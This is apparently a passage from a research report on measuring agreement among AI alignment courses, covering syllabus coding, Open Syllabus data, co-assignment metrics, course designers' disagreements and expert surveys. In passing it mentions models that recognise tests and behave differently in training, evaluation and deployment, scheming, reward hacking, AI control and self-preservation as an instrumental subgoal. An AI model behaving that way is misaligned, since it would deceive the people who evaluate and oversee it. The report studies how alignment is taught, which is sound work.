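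*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) found the same problem in a detailed study of six AI courses. All six addressed societal harms such as bias, privacy risks and misinformation, so a checklist would show complete agreement. Yet some courses traced these harms to particular choices about data, models or evaluation, while others criticised platforms without always explaining the technical causes. Courses on machine learning fairness and on ethics in language processing also examined specific components of AI systems, whereas the AI literacy course discussed AI tools more generally. Zare and colleagues didn't consider this difference in technical depth a weakness, because the courses had different purposes and audiences.

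A scale can recover some of this information. Coders could score a concept 1 if a course only mentions it or lists it as optional reading, 2 if the course teaches it in a session, and 3 if students must apply it in an exercise or project. They would then need weighted kappa, which treats the difference between 1 and 3 as more serious than the difference between 2 and 3. However, coders would disagree more, because course pages often have too little detail to distinguish a topic that gets ten minutes from one that gets an hour.

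A mark also doesn't show what a course means by the concept. Princeton's session on monitoring and control, for example, draws on control engineering rather than AI control. The codebook above treats these as separate concepts, so Princeton's entry is blank. A coder who looked only for the word "control" would have marked Princeton along with ARENA, BlueDot and MAIA.

Established fields have this difficulty too. *Psychology's Status as a Science* reports that introductory textbooks give ambiguous and conflicting definitions of "mind" and "behaviour", the discipline's central subjects. Many popular ones define the mind as nothing more than brain activity. A count of glossary terms would record the textbooks as agreeing on "mind" even where their definitions conflict.

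The remedy is to copy each course's definition into the dataset beside the mark and have the coders judge whether the definitions are compatible. The coders would have to leave courses that publish only topic titles as undecided until someone asked the instructor. Courses with matching definitions can still draw different conclusions from a concept, which a checklist does not measure.

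## Syllabus databases and counts of works assigned together

The comparisons so far cover a handful of courses, chosen partly because their reading lists were easy to find. Syllabus databases cover far more. The nonprofit Open Syllabus runs one of the largest, collecting university syllabi from the web and recording the books and articles on each one. A researcher can use it to count how many courses list a work and to see which other works are listed with it.

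### How Open Syllabus builds its database

Open Syllabus' *Spring 2026 Update* (May 22, 2026) reports a collection of 32.9 million syllabi, up from 18.9 million two and a half years earlier. It also reports 94 million citations of 4.4 million titles. Open Syllabus' *Dataset Documentation* gives 147 million extracted citations for the same version, so the two totals probably measure different things. About 75% of the syllabi come from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada.

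Most of the documents come from programs that crawl public university websites. Others come from two large web archives, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, and a few from teachers who contribute their own. According to Open Syllabus' *Data sources and processing*, a classifier then decides which documents are syllabi, and other software removes near-duplicates, which made up about half of the 30 million documents in an earlier version. The classifier also accepts short course pages, and only around half of the syllabi contain assigned readings.

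Open Syllabus finds the readings by using one model to pick out passages that look like citations and a second to split each passage into a title, an author and other parts. The software then searches about 100 million records of books and articles for a match. Open Syllabus says the process agrees with human labelling a little over 90% of the time.

Open Syllabus' *matches DataFrame* describes an older method that searched for a title and an author's surname within about ten words of each other. A sentence about Aristotle's views on politics could therefore look like a citation of his *Politics*, so a second model had to check each candidate. False matches are more likely when titles and surnames are made of common words, as with Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* compared with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

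A work counts once per syllabus, and optional readings count as much as required ones. The database has no enrolment figures, so a seminar has the same weight as an online course with thousands of students. The software also treats different terms and sections of a course as separate syllabi, so a professor who assigns the same list for five years can contribute five syllabi that reflect one person's choices.

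### The teaching score and the map of works

Open Syllabus gives each title a score from 1 to 100. It ranks the different syllabus counts in the database, converts the ranks to percentiles and drops the decimals. Suppose the counts take 3,000 different values, including every number from 1 to 30. A title on 30 syllabi would then score 1, even if most titles appeared only once or twice.

The real scale seems to behave this way, because only 28 titles score 100, far fewer than 1% of the millions that Open Syllabus ranks. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean a title is more common than half of the others. Many alignment works could share a score of 1 or 2 despite large differences in use, so the number of syllabi is more informative than the score.

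The organisation also publishes a map, the Co-Assignment Galaxy, which places works near each other if they tend to appear in the same kinds of courses. Open Syllabus' *Galaxy v2* (2021) explains how its developers made it:

1. They built a network that links each syllabus to the works on it.
2. They removed syllabi with fewer than four works or more than 50.
3. An algorithm called node2vec described each work's position in the network with 64 numbers, giving similar numbers to works with similar connections.
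4. They dropped works that appeared fewer than three times, which left about 1.1 million.
5. A second algorithm, UMAP, reduced the 64 numbers to two coordinates.

Two works can be close together on the map even if no syllabus assigns both, because courses assign them with the same other works. *Diving Deeper Into What 6 Million Syllabi Say About Higher Education* (Young, 2019) quotes David McClure, who helped build the project, as calling the map "almost more of an intuition pump than a piece of evidence".

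The length limits are a particular problem for alignment. Four of the seven lists compared by hand earlier have more than 50 readings, including optional ones, so the 2021 rule would exclude them if the software recognised every reading. It would also exclude a seminar built around one book, because its list would be too short.

### Three measures for a pair of works

Suppose a database contains N syllabi. One work appears on a of them, another on b, and both together on c. The measures are:

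Co-assignment count = c

Jaccard index = c / (a + b − c)

Lift = c / (ab / N)

The Jaccard index here compares the syllabi on which two works appear, rather than the works on two lists. Lift divides the observed count by ab/N, the count expected if instructors chose the two works independently. A lift of 1 means the works appear together as often as they would by chance.

Among 10,000 syllabi, for instance, works on 50 and 40 syllabi should meet on 50 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.2. If they actually appear together on 10, their lift is 10/0.2, or 50. The table compares this pair with two others (own calculations):

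| Syllabi with each work | Together | Expected | Jaccard index | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 1,500 | 600 | 300 | 0.21 | 2 |
| 50 and 40 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 50 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.33 | 2,500 |

The co-assignment count is biased towards popular works. The first pair has by far the highest count, but two works this common would often be assigned together by chance. For the same reason, a style guide or a standard textbook can appear alongside almost any other work.

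Lift corrects for popularity but overrates rare works. The last pair has a lift 50 times that of the middle pair, based on a single shared syllabus. Two particular rare works are unlikely to appear together by chance, but a large database has a huge number of such pairs. If 10,000 works each appeared on two of the 10,000 syllabi at random, they would form about 50 million pairs, and roughly 20,000 of those would appear together by chance (own calculation). Almost all of the 20,000 would have a lift of 2,500. The middle pair would rank below them, even though the probability of its works sharing 10 or more syllabi by chance is less than one in a trillion.

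Real data also contain many rare works. Nearly half of the 933,000 works in an early version of the Open Syllabus database appeared only once, according to an article by the project's founders that The Living Library reposted. The Jaccard index has a similar weakness, since it too is highest for the rarest pair in the table.

The usual remedy is to set a minimum, such as five shared syllabi, and report the count beside the lift. But if one instructor assigns the same two obscure papers for five years and nobody else assigns them, the pair still meets the minimum, with a lift of 2,000 (own calculation). Counting shared institutions as well as shared syllabi would reveal such cases.

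The choice of N matters just as much. If the 10,000 syllabi cover every subject, two AI works will have a high lift simply because both belong in AI courses. Suppose 500 of the syllabi are for AI courses, and both works in the middle row appear only in those. The expected count within those 500 is 4, and the lift falls from 50 to 2.5. The lower figure is the useful one for finding a shared alignment literature, because it shows whether AI courses pair these works more often than other AI readings. The Jaccard index is 0.13 in both calculations.

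### What the database can show for four alignment works

Four well-known works would make a good test:

- Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of AI that far exceeds human abilities
- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on ways that machine learning systems can cause accidents
- Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book proposing that AI systems should remain uncertain about what people want
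- Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book about machine learning and human values

Open Syllabus keeps its current data behind an account, so this section has no syllabus counts, teaching fields or co-assigned works for any of the four. The free version of Analytics, its search tool, stops at 2019 and doesn't show syllabi, according to Open Syllabus' *Learn about learning*.

That cutoff would be a serious limitation even for someone willing to use old figures. *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, too late for most courses that year. *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2020) announced *The Alignment Problem* as newly released in October 2020, so any count for it in the free data would be an error. Such errors are possible because Open Syllabus dates only about 90% of courses correctly.

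Anyone can look up the works in the full version of Open Syllabus by signing up for a 30-day trial. An overview by Open Syllabus (2023) describes how users usually search for a title, see which works instructors often assign with it, follow its use over time and view the syllabi. A script would probably struggle to do this because, since March 2026, visitors to the site have had to pass checks that block bots.

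Searching by title as well as author can find works that an author search misses. Harzing (2024), in *Open Syllabus*, tested the full version on her own publications in international business. Analytics credited her edited textbook to only one of its editors, so she could find it only by title. Her search of Analytics also missed four of her articles that appeared in the Galaxy on between 6 and 24 syllabi. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has several authors and could have the same problem, so a low count is a reason to search the Galaxy too.

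The researcher should also record the version number, because counts can rise without a change in teaching. Open Syllabus' *Changelog* lists about 25 million new citation matches in version 2.2, which added only 1.8 million syllabi. Version 2.3 introduced a new way of removing near-duplicates, which could lower a count. Figures from different versions are therefore poor evidence of a trend, but figures for different years within one version at least come from the same software.

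Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research outside academic journals, is another possible source. Its page for a work can show how many syllabi list it, at which institutions and in which subjects. The breakdown by institution can be quite incomplete: on one page, 12 of the 27 syllabi have no identified institution. Academic researchers can also request anonymised data from Open Syllabus if their university signs an agreement. Open Syllabus has announced a large open release for non-commercial use, which would let anyone calculate lift for these works directly.

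### Courses and readings the database misses

Open Syllabus estimated that it covered around 6% of US courses when it held about 21 million syllabi, so the share may now be higher. If the database were a random 6% of courses, a work that 20 US courses assigned would have a 29% chance of not appearing in it (own calculation). For a subject taught in few universities, a work's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that no course assigns it.

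The collection isn't a random sample either, since it favours syllabi on public university websites. BlueDot, ARENA and MATS fall outside it, as do many student groups. Columbia University Effective Altruism, for example, kept the reading list for its adaptation of AGISF in a Google document. A researcher can easily check this gap by counting such lists by hand, as in the earlier comparison, and reporting the results separately from the university figures.

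Crawlers also cannot reach the readings for some university courses. Stanford University's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* has a public description, but its schedule and assignments are in a document for invited students. A crawler could record the course but no readings, which would raise the number of alignment courses but not the count for any text.

People inside a university can sometimes see more syllabi than outsiders can. Harvard University's *Syllabus Explorer* draws on internal course data and lets users search syllabi and compare courses by their wording. An outsider would have to ask the instructors. Writing to the instructors of every known alignment course would be practical because there are still fairly few such courses, but some instructors might not reply.

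Among the readings themselves, forum posts are probably the biggest gap in Open Syllabus. The catalogue it uses combines library records, OpenAlex (an index of research publications) and databases of free books. Preprints such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* have a reasonable chance of being in it, but most blog posts probably do not. University teachers do use such posts. The references for one Stanford University lecture on alignment include a Medium post by Paul Christiano and a LessWrong post credited only to "evhub". Even if the catalogue listed the second post under Evan Hubinger's real name, his surname wouldn't match "evhub".

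A database that contains little besides books and papers could miss the strongest agreement in the hand count. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* is an online essay and one of only two works that were core on three lists. At least four of the 17 works on three or more lists, counting optional readings, are blog posts or online essays (own count). A researcher using such a database might wrongly conclude that alignment courses share only books and papers.

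Abbreviations cause a similar problem for books. Taciuch's syllabus for *Honors 360*, a 2023 course at George Mason University, lists one week's reading as "Bostrom SI ch 1-2". A person who knows the subject would recognise this as *Superintelligence*, but software that searches for titles would probably miss it unless the full title appeared elsewhere on the syllabus.

A researcher can test for these misses by searching the text of the syllabi instead of their citations. The full version of Analytics includes a tool, Trends, that finds words and phrases in course descriptions and other text. A search for "AI alignment" or "superintelligence" should find courses whose readings the software failed to match. "Alignment" alone would be a poor search term because it is also used for comparing gene sequences and matching lessons to standards. The researcher could then compare the database's records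 for a sample of these courses with the original syllabi by hand and estimate how many readings the database missed.

The delay in collection is harder to correct. New courses enter the database slowly because Open Syllabus revisits university websites at intervals, and in May 2026, 2021 was still the year with the most syllabi. Courses that started after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are therefore probably underrepresented.

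Dividing a work's count by the number of syllabi from the same year helps correct for differences in how many syllabi were collected. If a work is on 30 of 3 million syllabi in one year and on 20 of 1 million in a later year, its count has fallen but its share has doubled. Shares can still mislead if the first syllabi to arrive come from unusual universities. Karaganis (2023), who directs Open Syllabus, found that openly licensed textbooks rose from about 0.2% of US syllabi in 2014 to 0.8% in 2021 and then appeared to decline in 2022. He warned that the latest figures can be uneven because of the lag in collecting syllabi. For alignment, it is safer to leave out the most recent years and check current courses by hand.

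Karaganis also argues that university curricula change slowly, even after major shifts in knowledge and technology. If so, even complete data would show new alignment papers spreading gradually. A low count for a 2024 paper could mean that instructors rejected it, that they haven't revised their courses yet, or that the database lacks their latest syllabi. Only asking instructors could distinguish the first two explanations.

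### Books assigned outside alignment courses

A high count can mislead too, because many instructors assign these books in courses on other subjects. The University of Florida's *Philosophy of AI Syllabus Spring 2021* (2021) describes a course that begins with intelligence and whether a computer could think or understand. Students work through *Superintelligence* only in the last unit, using the earlier topics to evaluate it critically. The database would count this assignment the same as one in a technical course that uses Bostrom's argument to motivate everything that follows.

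A first check would be to break down the syllabi by field. If most of those that include *Superintelligence* were in philosophy, its count would be weak evidence about technical training. But software assigns the field labels, and in Open Syllabus's tests, only 83% of the philosophy labels and 74% of the computer science labels were correct. Nor is a field label enough to determine whether a course teaches alignment. The Florida course covers whether people could reasonably hope to control an AI, and Phil 122 at Queens College is a philosophy course mainly about AI safety.

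The better check is to read the syllabi. With a trial account, a researcher can view anonymised descriptions, topic outlines and assigned texts, and could count only courses with at least one session on alignment. Two people could sort the courses independently, as with a concept checklist. They would still struggle to tell how an instructor used a book, because the anonymised versions omit detailed assignments. Karaganis told Young that instructors often assign works to criticise them.

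## Disagreement among course designers and experts on what should be taught

A syllabus rarely shows why an instructor chose a text. Some course designers have explained their choices publicly, which helps show whether two lists differ because the designers disagree or because they teach different kinds of students.

The comparison below covers Boaz Barak's Harvard course, BlueDot's earlier alignment course, Roger Grosse's course at the University of Toronto, Stanford's Aligning Superintelligence and Redwood Research's reading list. The designers wrote their descriptions between 2024 and 2026, except Stanford's, which is undated, so some may have changed their minds since.

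### Which harms are central

Barak took the broadest view. In *Call for suggestions*, posted before the course began, he listed malfunction, misuse, social upheaval, arms races, surveillance, bias, misalignment and loss of control. He noted in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* that forecasts for the next decade range from utopia to catastrophe, which is a good reason to prepare students for several kinds of harm.

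BlueDot was more selective. On the page for the October 2024 round of AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, it warned applicants that the course would not cover every risk or ethical concern and "primarily focuses on catastrophic risks from future AI systems", but added that many of the same methods also help with other areas of AI safety. Stanford University goes further and excludes biased products, misinformation and misuse. It treats misuse as a misalignment between people rather than between an AI and its operator.

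Grosse gave the fullest argument for a narrower course. He called privacy, bias, misinformation, unemployment and military arms races pressing problems, but argued that they follow directly from what developers designed AI to do. A general, autonomous system could also cause harm in areas that nobody thought to check, such as biotechnology or cyberwarfare. Leaving a harm out of a course is therefore weak evidence that the designer thinks it unimportant.

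According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers often treat alignment as a formal property to verify, and use benchmarks in place of moral criteria. Students taught this approach could learn to meet benchmarks without asking whose values the benchmarks reflect. This objection applies more to Stanford, which leaves out how to combine people's conflicting preferences, than to Grosse, who planned to cover it using social choice theory.

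The broad approach has critics too. A commenter on *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, an account by Barak's head teaching assistant, worried that courses with close ties to OpenAI might dismiss long-term dangers in favour of immediate harms that could embarrass AI companies. The commenter's main example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The Harvard course did include a session on that subject, though the schedule doesn't show how seriously the session treated the danger. Another commenter thought the OpenAI connection was acceptable if the instructor told students that working with a leading AI company is controversial.

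A broad course also covers each topic in less depth, as Barak acknowledged in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025). He called the course a "tasting menu" and said that many of its topics deserved courses of their own, but he was not sure he wanted to change that.

The designers also differ over the goal of alignment. Stanford defines it as making a superintelligence follow its operator's intent, while Grosse wrote about human values. Barak listed as an open question whether an AI should follow instructions, have good values, or do something else.

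### Whether work on current models carries over to more capable ones

Barak organised his course around measurement and scale. He argued that once AI researchers can measure an objective, they can usually improve performance on it. Safety is harder to measure because it can involve worst-case behaviour and forms of cheating that are difficult to define. Because AI systems keep growing, he wanted students to ask whether each safety problem, and each remedy, would get better or worse with scale. On this view, researchers can test whether a method still works at larger scales by trying it on increasingly large models.

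A trend may break when models learn to recognise tests. One Redwood Research employee urged Barak to spend a large part of the course on scheming. Barak replied that he wanted to discuss why models might distinguish between training, evaluation and deployment and behave differently in each. Redwood Research's optional reading includes an essay arguing that behavioural tests are unlikely to provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming. If the essay is right, good results on current tests are weak evidence about a more capable model that has a reason to hide its aims.

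Another commenter wanted Barak to teach "barriers", or reasons whole classes of solutions cannot work. The idea comes from complexity theory, where researchers have shown that certain types of proof cannot settle whether P equals NP, an open problem about whether answers that are easy to check are also easy to find. The commenter's example was that developers may get only one attempt at making a fully superhuman AI safe. If so, any method that requires observing such an AI first will fail. The commenter admitted that barriers in alignment are much less precise than those in mathematics.

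A defender of more tractable work drew a different conclusion from the same comparison. Complexity theorists seldom attack P versus NP directly because they know the direct approaches fail, so they work on related problems that might help. Many alignment researchers similarly found they could not write down a complete solution, and turned to problems where they hoped to make some progress on the hard part. Someone replied that this seemed generally correct, but that the field still lacks good resources explaining what the hard part is.

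This defence works only if the tractable problems bear on the hard one, which the two sides dispute. Redwood leaves the matter to its readers, asking them what motivations current models seem to have and how much, if anything, this reveals about future models. It also suggests checking its authors' predictions against recent evidence, which is a sensible test for any course that makes claims about systems nobody has built yet.

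### How much theory of agents to teach

One commenter on Barak's post recommended an overview of agent foundations, especially Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can reason about one smarter than itself. The commenter conceded that trying to solve decision theory completely "seems like a bit of a detour", but thought the discussion would show students important obstacles to theoretical and experimental research.

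Barak answered that these questions were close to his own background in computational complexity, which includes methods for a weak agent to verify a strong agent's work, but he still planned to keep the course "very empirical". The commenter objected that rigorous empirical science needs some theory, and that Barak had not taken a purely empirical approach when he taught cryptography, which also deals with adversaries. The comparison is good because failing to break a code in experiments does not show that nobody can break it.

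But the commenter also wondered whether the central problem was too hard to solve before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can act competently across many domains. That possibility weakens the case for making agent theory a research priority, but a course could still include a lecture on why the problem is hard.

Grosse planned to spend roughly half of his course on idealised models, such as perfect planners, and the other half on practical techniques for language models. He argued that researchers can often make precise statements about how an idealised system would behave, then change the assumptions to see whether the conclusions still hold. This is useful for studying systems that do not exist yet. Grosse accepted that real systems would differ from the models in crucial ways, and left open how well the idea of aligning a system's motivations applies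 to language models.

Stanford's course puts "special emphasis on formalizing ideas" and recommends that students first take a course on agents, such as one in reinforcement learning or economics. Its notes begin with reinforcement learning, then cover the interface between an operator and an agent, reward hacking, and how an AI can learn a reward it is uncertain about. The course page gives no reason for the emphasis on formalizing, so Grosse's argument is better developed.

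Syllabi may also differ because programmes specialise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recommends ARENA for engineering and the Iliad Intensive for theory. The Iliad Intensive is a month-long, full-time course for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. If the two programmes had almost no readings in common, that might reflect a division of labour more than a disagreement.

Harvard's students also wanted more technical depth. They suggested more technical lectures, more interpretability and optional problem sets, but didn't specifically ask for agent theory. These suggestions give only a rough picture of the class, since they come from a questionnaire that 21 of 69 students answered, and the head teaching assistant used ChatGPT to summarise the answers.

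### How much governance to teach

These courses differ widely in how much governance they cover. BlueDot sent policymakers to a separate course, and Stanford excluded questions about how to govern a world with superintelligence. Barak wanted to cover company frameworks and regulation while keeping 80% of his course technical. Redwood gives governance and strategy one of its four core weeks.

Teaching technical alignment and governance separately gives technical students more time for technical work. But a safety method helps only if developers use it, and a course without governance omits part of what determines whether they do. MATS asked its fellows how to reduce the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI system aligned. If that cost is high, companies may not accept it without regulation or outside pressure.

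In the replies to Barak, one commenter suggested eight legal texts (by my count), including some of their own. One text proposes changing liability law so that it deters catastrophic risks before they occur. Another argues for regulating AI systems as a whole instead of particular applications. Both give technical students concrete proposals to examine and are probably more useful to them than a general policy survey.

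One practical reason to leave governance out is that technical instructors may not know which readings are best. Redwood's author was "significantly less confident" in the recommendations for the governance week than in the others. Time is also short in a broad course. When a group exercise at Harvard took much longer than planned, Barak postponed the material on responsible scaling and catastrophic risks.

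Barak's descriptions also fill two gaps in the earlier concept table. He named regulation and responsible scaling among his lecture topics and said evaluations would play a significant part, so Harvard should have a "Yes" for both governance and evaluations. It would then share eight concepts with BlueDot's current course, although the two courses have no core readings in common (own count).

### What designers' accounts reveal about shared texts

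Low overlap between syllabi sometimes comes from an instructor's habits. Barak said he had never been able to teach from someone else's material and did not intend to adopt any curriculum wholesale. The small number of matches between his Harvard syllabus and others is therefore poor evidence that he rejected other designers' choices.

A match can also be less independent than it looks. The Redwood employee who wrote to Barak recommended Carlsmith's report on scheming, which Harvard later listed. Harvard and Redwood counted as separate sources for the report in the earlier correction for course families. Barak may already have known the report, but the recommendation makes the match weaker evidence that Harvard and Redwood chose it independently.

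Designers who independently choose the same text may want students to do different things with it. MATS assigned Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. The organisers thought both were good but advised anyone with time for only one to read Christiano's. They asked fellows to identify the most important disagreements and explain how research priorities should change depending on who was right.

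MATS listed the reply under the question of how many tries people get at alignment. The answer to that question affects what researchers should work on. Experiments on weaker systems are valuable if developers can learn a lot from those systems' failures, but researchers have more reason to look for methods they can justify in advance if the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again.

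The commenter who wanted Barak to teach barriers recommended *AGI Ruin* as a source of constraints that any solution must satisfy. A course built on that suggestion would use the same text as MATS, but its students would start from Yudkowsky's claims, while MATS fellows would weigh them against Christiano's.

### Recording the role a text plays

A coder can capture some of this difference by giving each assigned text a role, based only on written evidence such as notes, discussion questions and exercises:

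| Role | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | A note recommends the text as a guide, or later tasks rely on its claims | Carlsmith's report at MATS |
| One side of a dispute | The course also lists a reply, or asks students to compare positions | Christiano's reply at MATS |
| Target of criticism | The main task is to find faults in the text | Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat humanity, at MATS |
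| Example of a method | A note recommends the approach rather than the conclusion | Ryan Kidd's essay on prioritising research, at MATS |
| Unclear | The list gives only a title | Many entries on other lists |

The role describes the students' task, not the designer's opinion. MATS asked students which of Karnofsky's premises would have to be false for his conclusion to fail, and how plausible it was that he had made a mistake. An instructor who agreed with Karnofsky could ask the same questions, since looking for weaknesses is a normal way to study an argument.

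The same text can have different roles in two courses. MATS recommended Carlsmith's full report because it examines many considerations that bear on how likely deceptive alignment is. Redwood asks readers to estimate the probability of scheming twice, once from the report's arguments and once from everything they believe, and offers an optional rebuttal of one of those arguments. Under the rules above, the report counts as a foundation at MATS and as one side of a dispute at Redwood, though another coder might reasonably call it a foundation in both.

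Two people should code the roles independently and calculate kappa, as with a concept checklist. For any pair of courses, they can then calculate:

Role agreement = (shared texts with the same role) / (shared texts with a known role in both courses)

Suppose two courses share ten texts. The coders can determine the role of six in both courses, and four of the six match, so role agreement is 4/6, or 67%. The true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if the other four texts all differ, to 80%, if they all match. Researchers should report this range because many reading lists have few notes. They could narrow it by asking designers about the unclear texts, which wouldn't take long for lists this small.

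### What surveys of scientists and AI experts found

Surveys can reach people who have never published a reading list. The 1972 survey by Lodahl and Gordon, which Pfeffer reviewed, is the model for measuring consensus this way. Respondents from four fields ranked those fields, plus biology, economics and psychology, by "consensus over paradigms (law, theory, and methodology)".

Physics and chemistry ranked highest on theory, and sociology and political science ranked lowest. Evans and colleagues note that physicists and sociologists agreed on this order. In a 1973 paper, Lodahl and Gordon found that social scientists reported less agreement over course content. This finding is more useful than the ranking for studying curricula, because respondents could rank a field low on theory while still agreeing on what beginners should learn.

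No comparable ranking includes alignment, but a survey of AI experts covers some alignment concepts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He found most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship in Cambridge, where he also ran the project.

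The sample of safety researchers is tiny. Field gives their share as 9.3%, and his percentages for the four career groups fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, which makes eight safety researchers rather than about ten. Their average answers are all multiples of one seventh, so those averages probably come from seven people (own calculations).

The figures on familiarity use the whole sample and are more reliable:

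| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well, so the share who had heard of it must be higher.

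Most of the AI experts knew little or nothing about scalable oversight, even though BlueDot, MAIA and Princeton all teach it. Their unfamiliarity with specialist terms was not limited to safety, as 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

The experts agreed more on a general statement than on specific ones. Seventy-seven percent said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both (own calculation). A course designer could therefore find wide support for including catastrophic risk but little agreement about how to present it.

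Field describes two clusters of belief, one that AI is a tool people can control and switch off, and the other that it is an agent that may develop drives of its own. Respondents who knew more about safety concepts tended towards the second. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

He suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the causation could run the other way. He highlights a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated, but this explains only about 5% of the variation (own calculation).

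Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random: three contained warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article for comparison. Opinions changed little, and he could not show that any text had an effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text (own calculation). A test this small, using texts that take under five minutes to read, is weak evidence of what an eight-week course does.

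Surveys can also reveal beliefs behind the choice of readings. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. On a five-point agreement scale, the few safety researchers averaged 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics. Someone who expects AGI to need new methods has less reason to think that lessons from current models will carry over. Two designers could disagree about this and still assign the same paper on evaluations.

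### Asking teachers what newcomers should learn

One search in October 2026 found no survey asking alignment researchers or teachers what newcomers should learn. *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers* (2026) reports the closest model from a neighbouring subject, a survey of people with experience teaching software engineering. The survey was advertised on LinkedIn, X and other social media for 60 days in 2025 and received 48 responses. The researchers removed seven incomplete responses and five from people unsure about more than half of the topics, which left 36.

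The survey separates what courses cover from what instructors want them to cover. For each topic, respondents could say that their teaching covered it to the expected depth, or that it did not but should. The researchers counted both answers as support for teaching the topic. Markov chains and back-propagation (the standard method for training neural networks) had only moderate coverage, but many of the respondents who did not cover them thought they should. A concept checklist would show these topics as absent from many courses without recording the support for them.

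An alignment survey could ask the designers of every known course the same question about the twelve concepts from the earlier checklist and agent foundations. It should also let them say that newcomers don't need a concept, since a blank on a checklist could mean either a lack of time or a deliberate choice. Sending the survey to a fixed list of courses would let researchers calculate a response rate, which they can't do with an open link on social media.

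Students should be asked a separate set of questions. Those who answered the Harvard questionnaire wanted more time to question guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims in AI safety research. A few thought that recording nearly every session discouraged candid discussion. Designers who assign opposing texts may assume that students will argue about them, but only students can report whether they felt able to.
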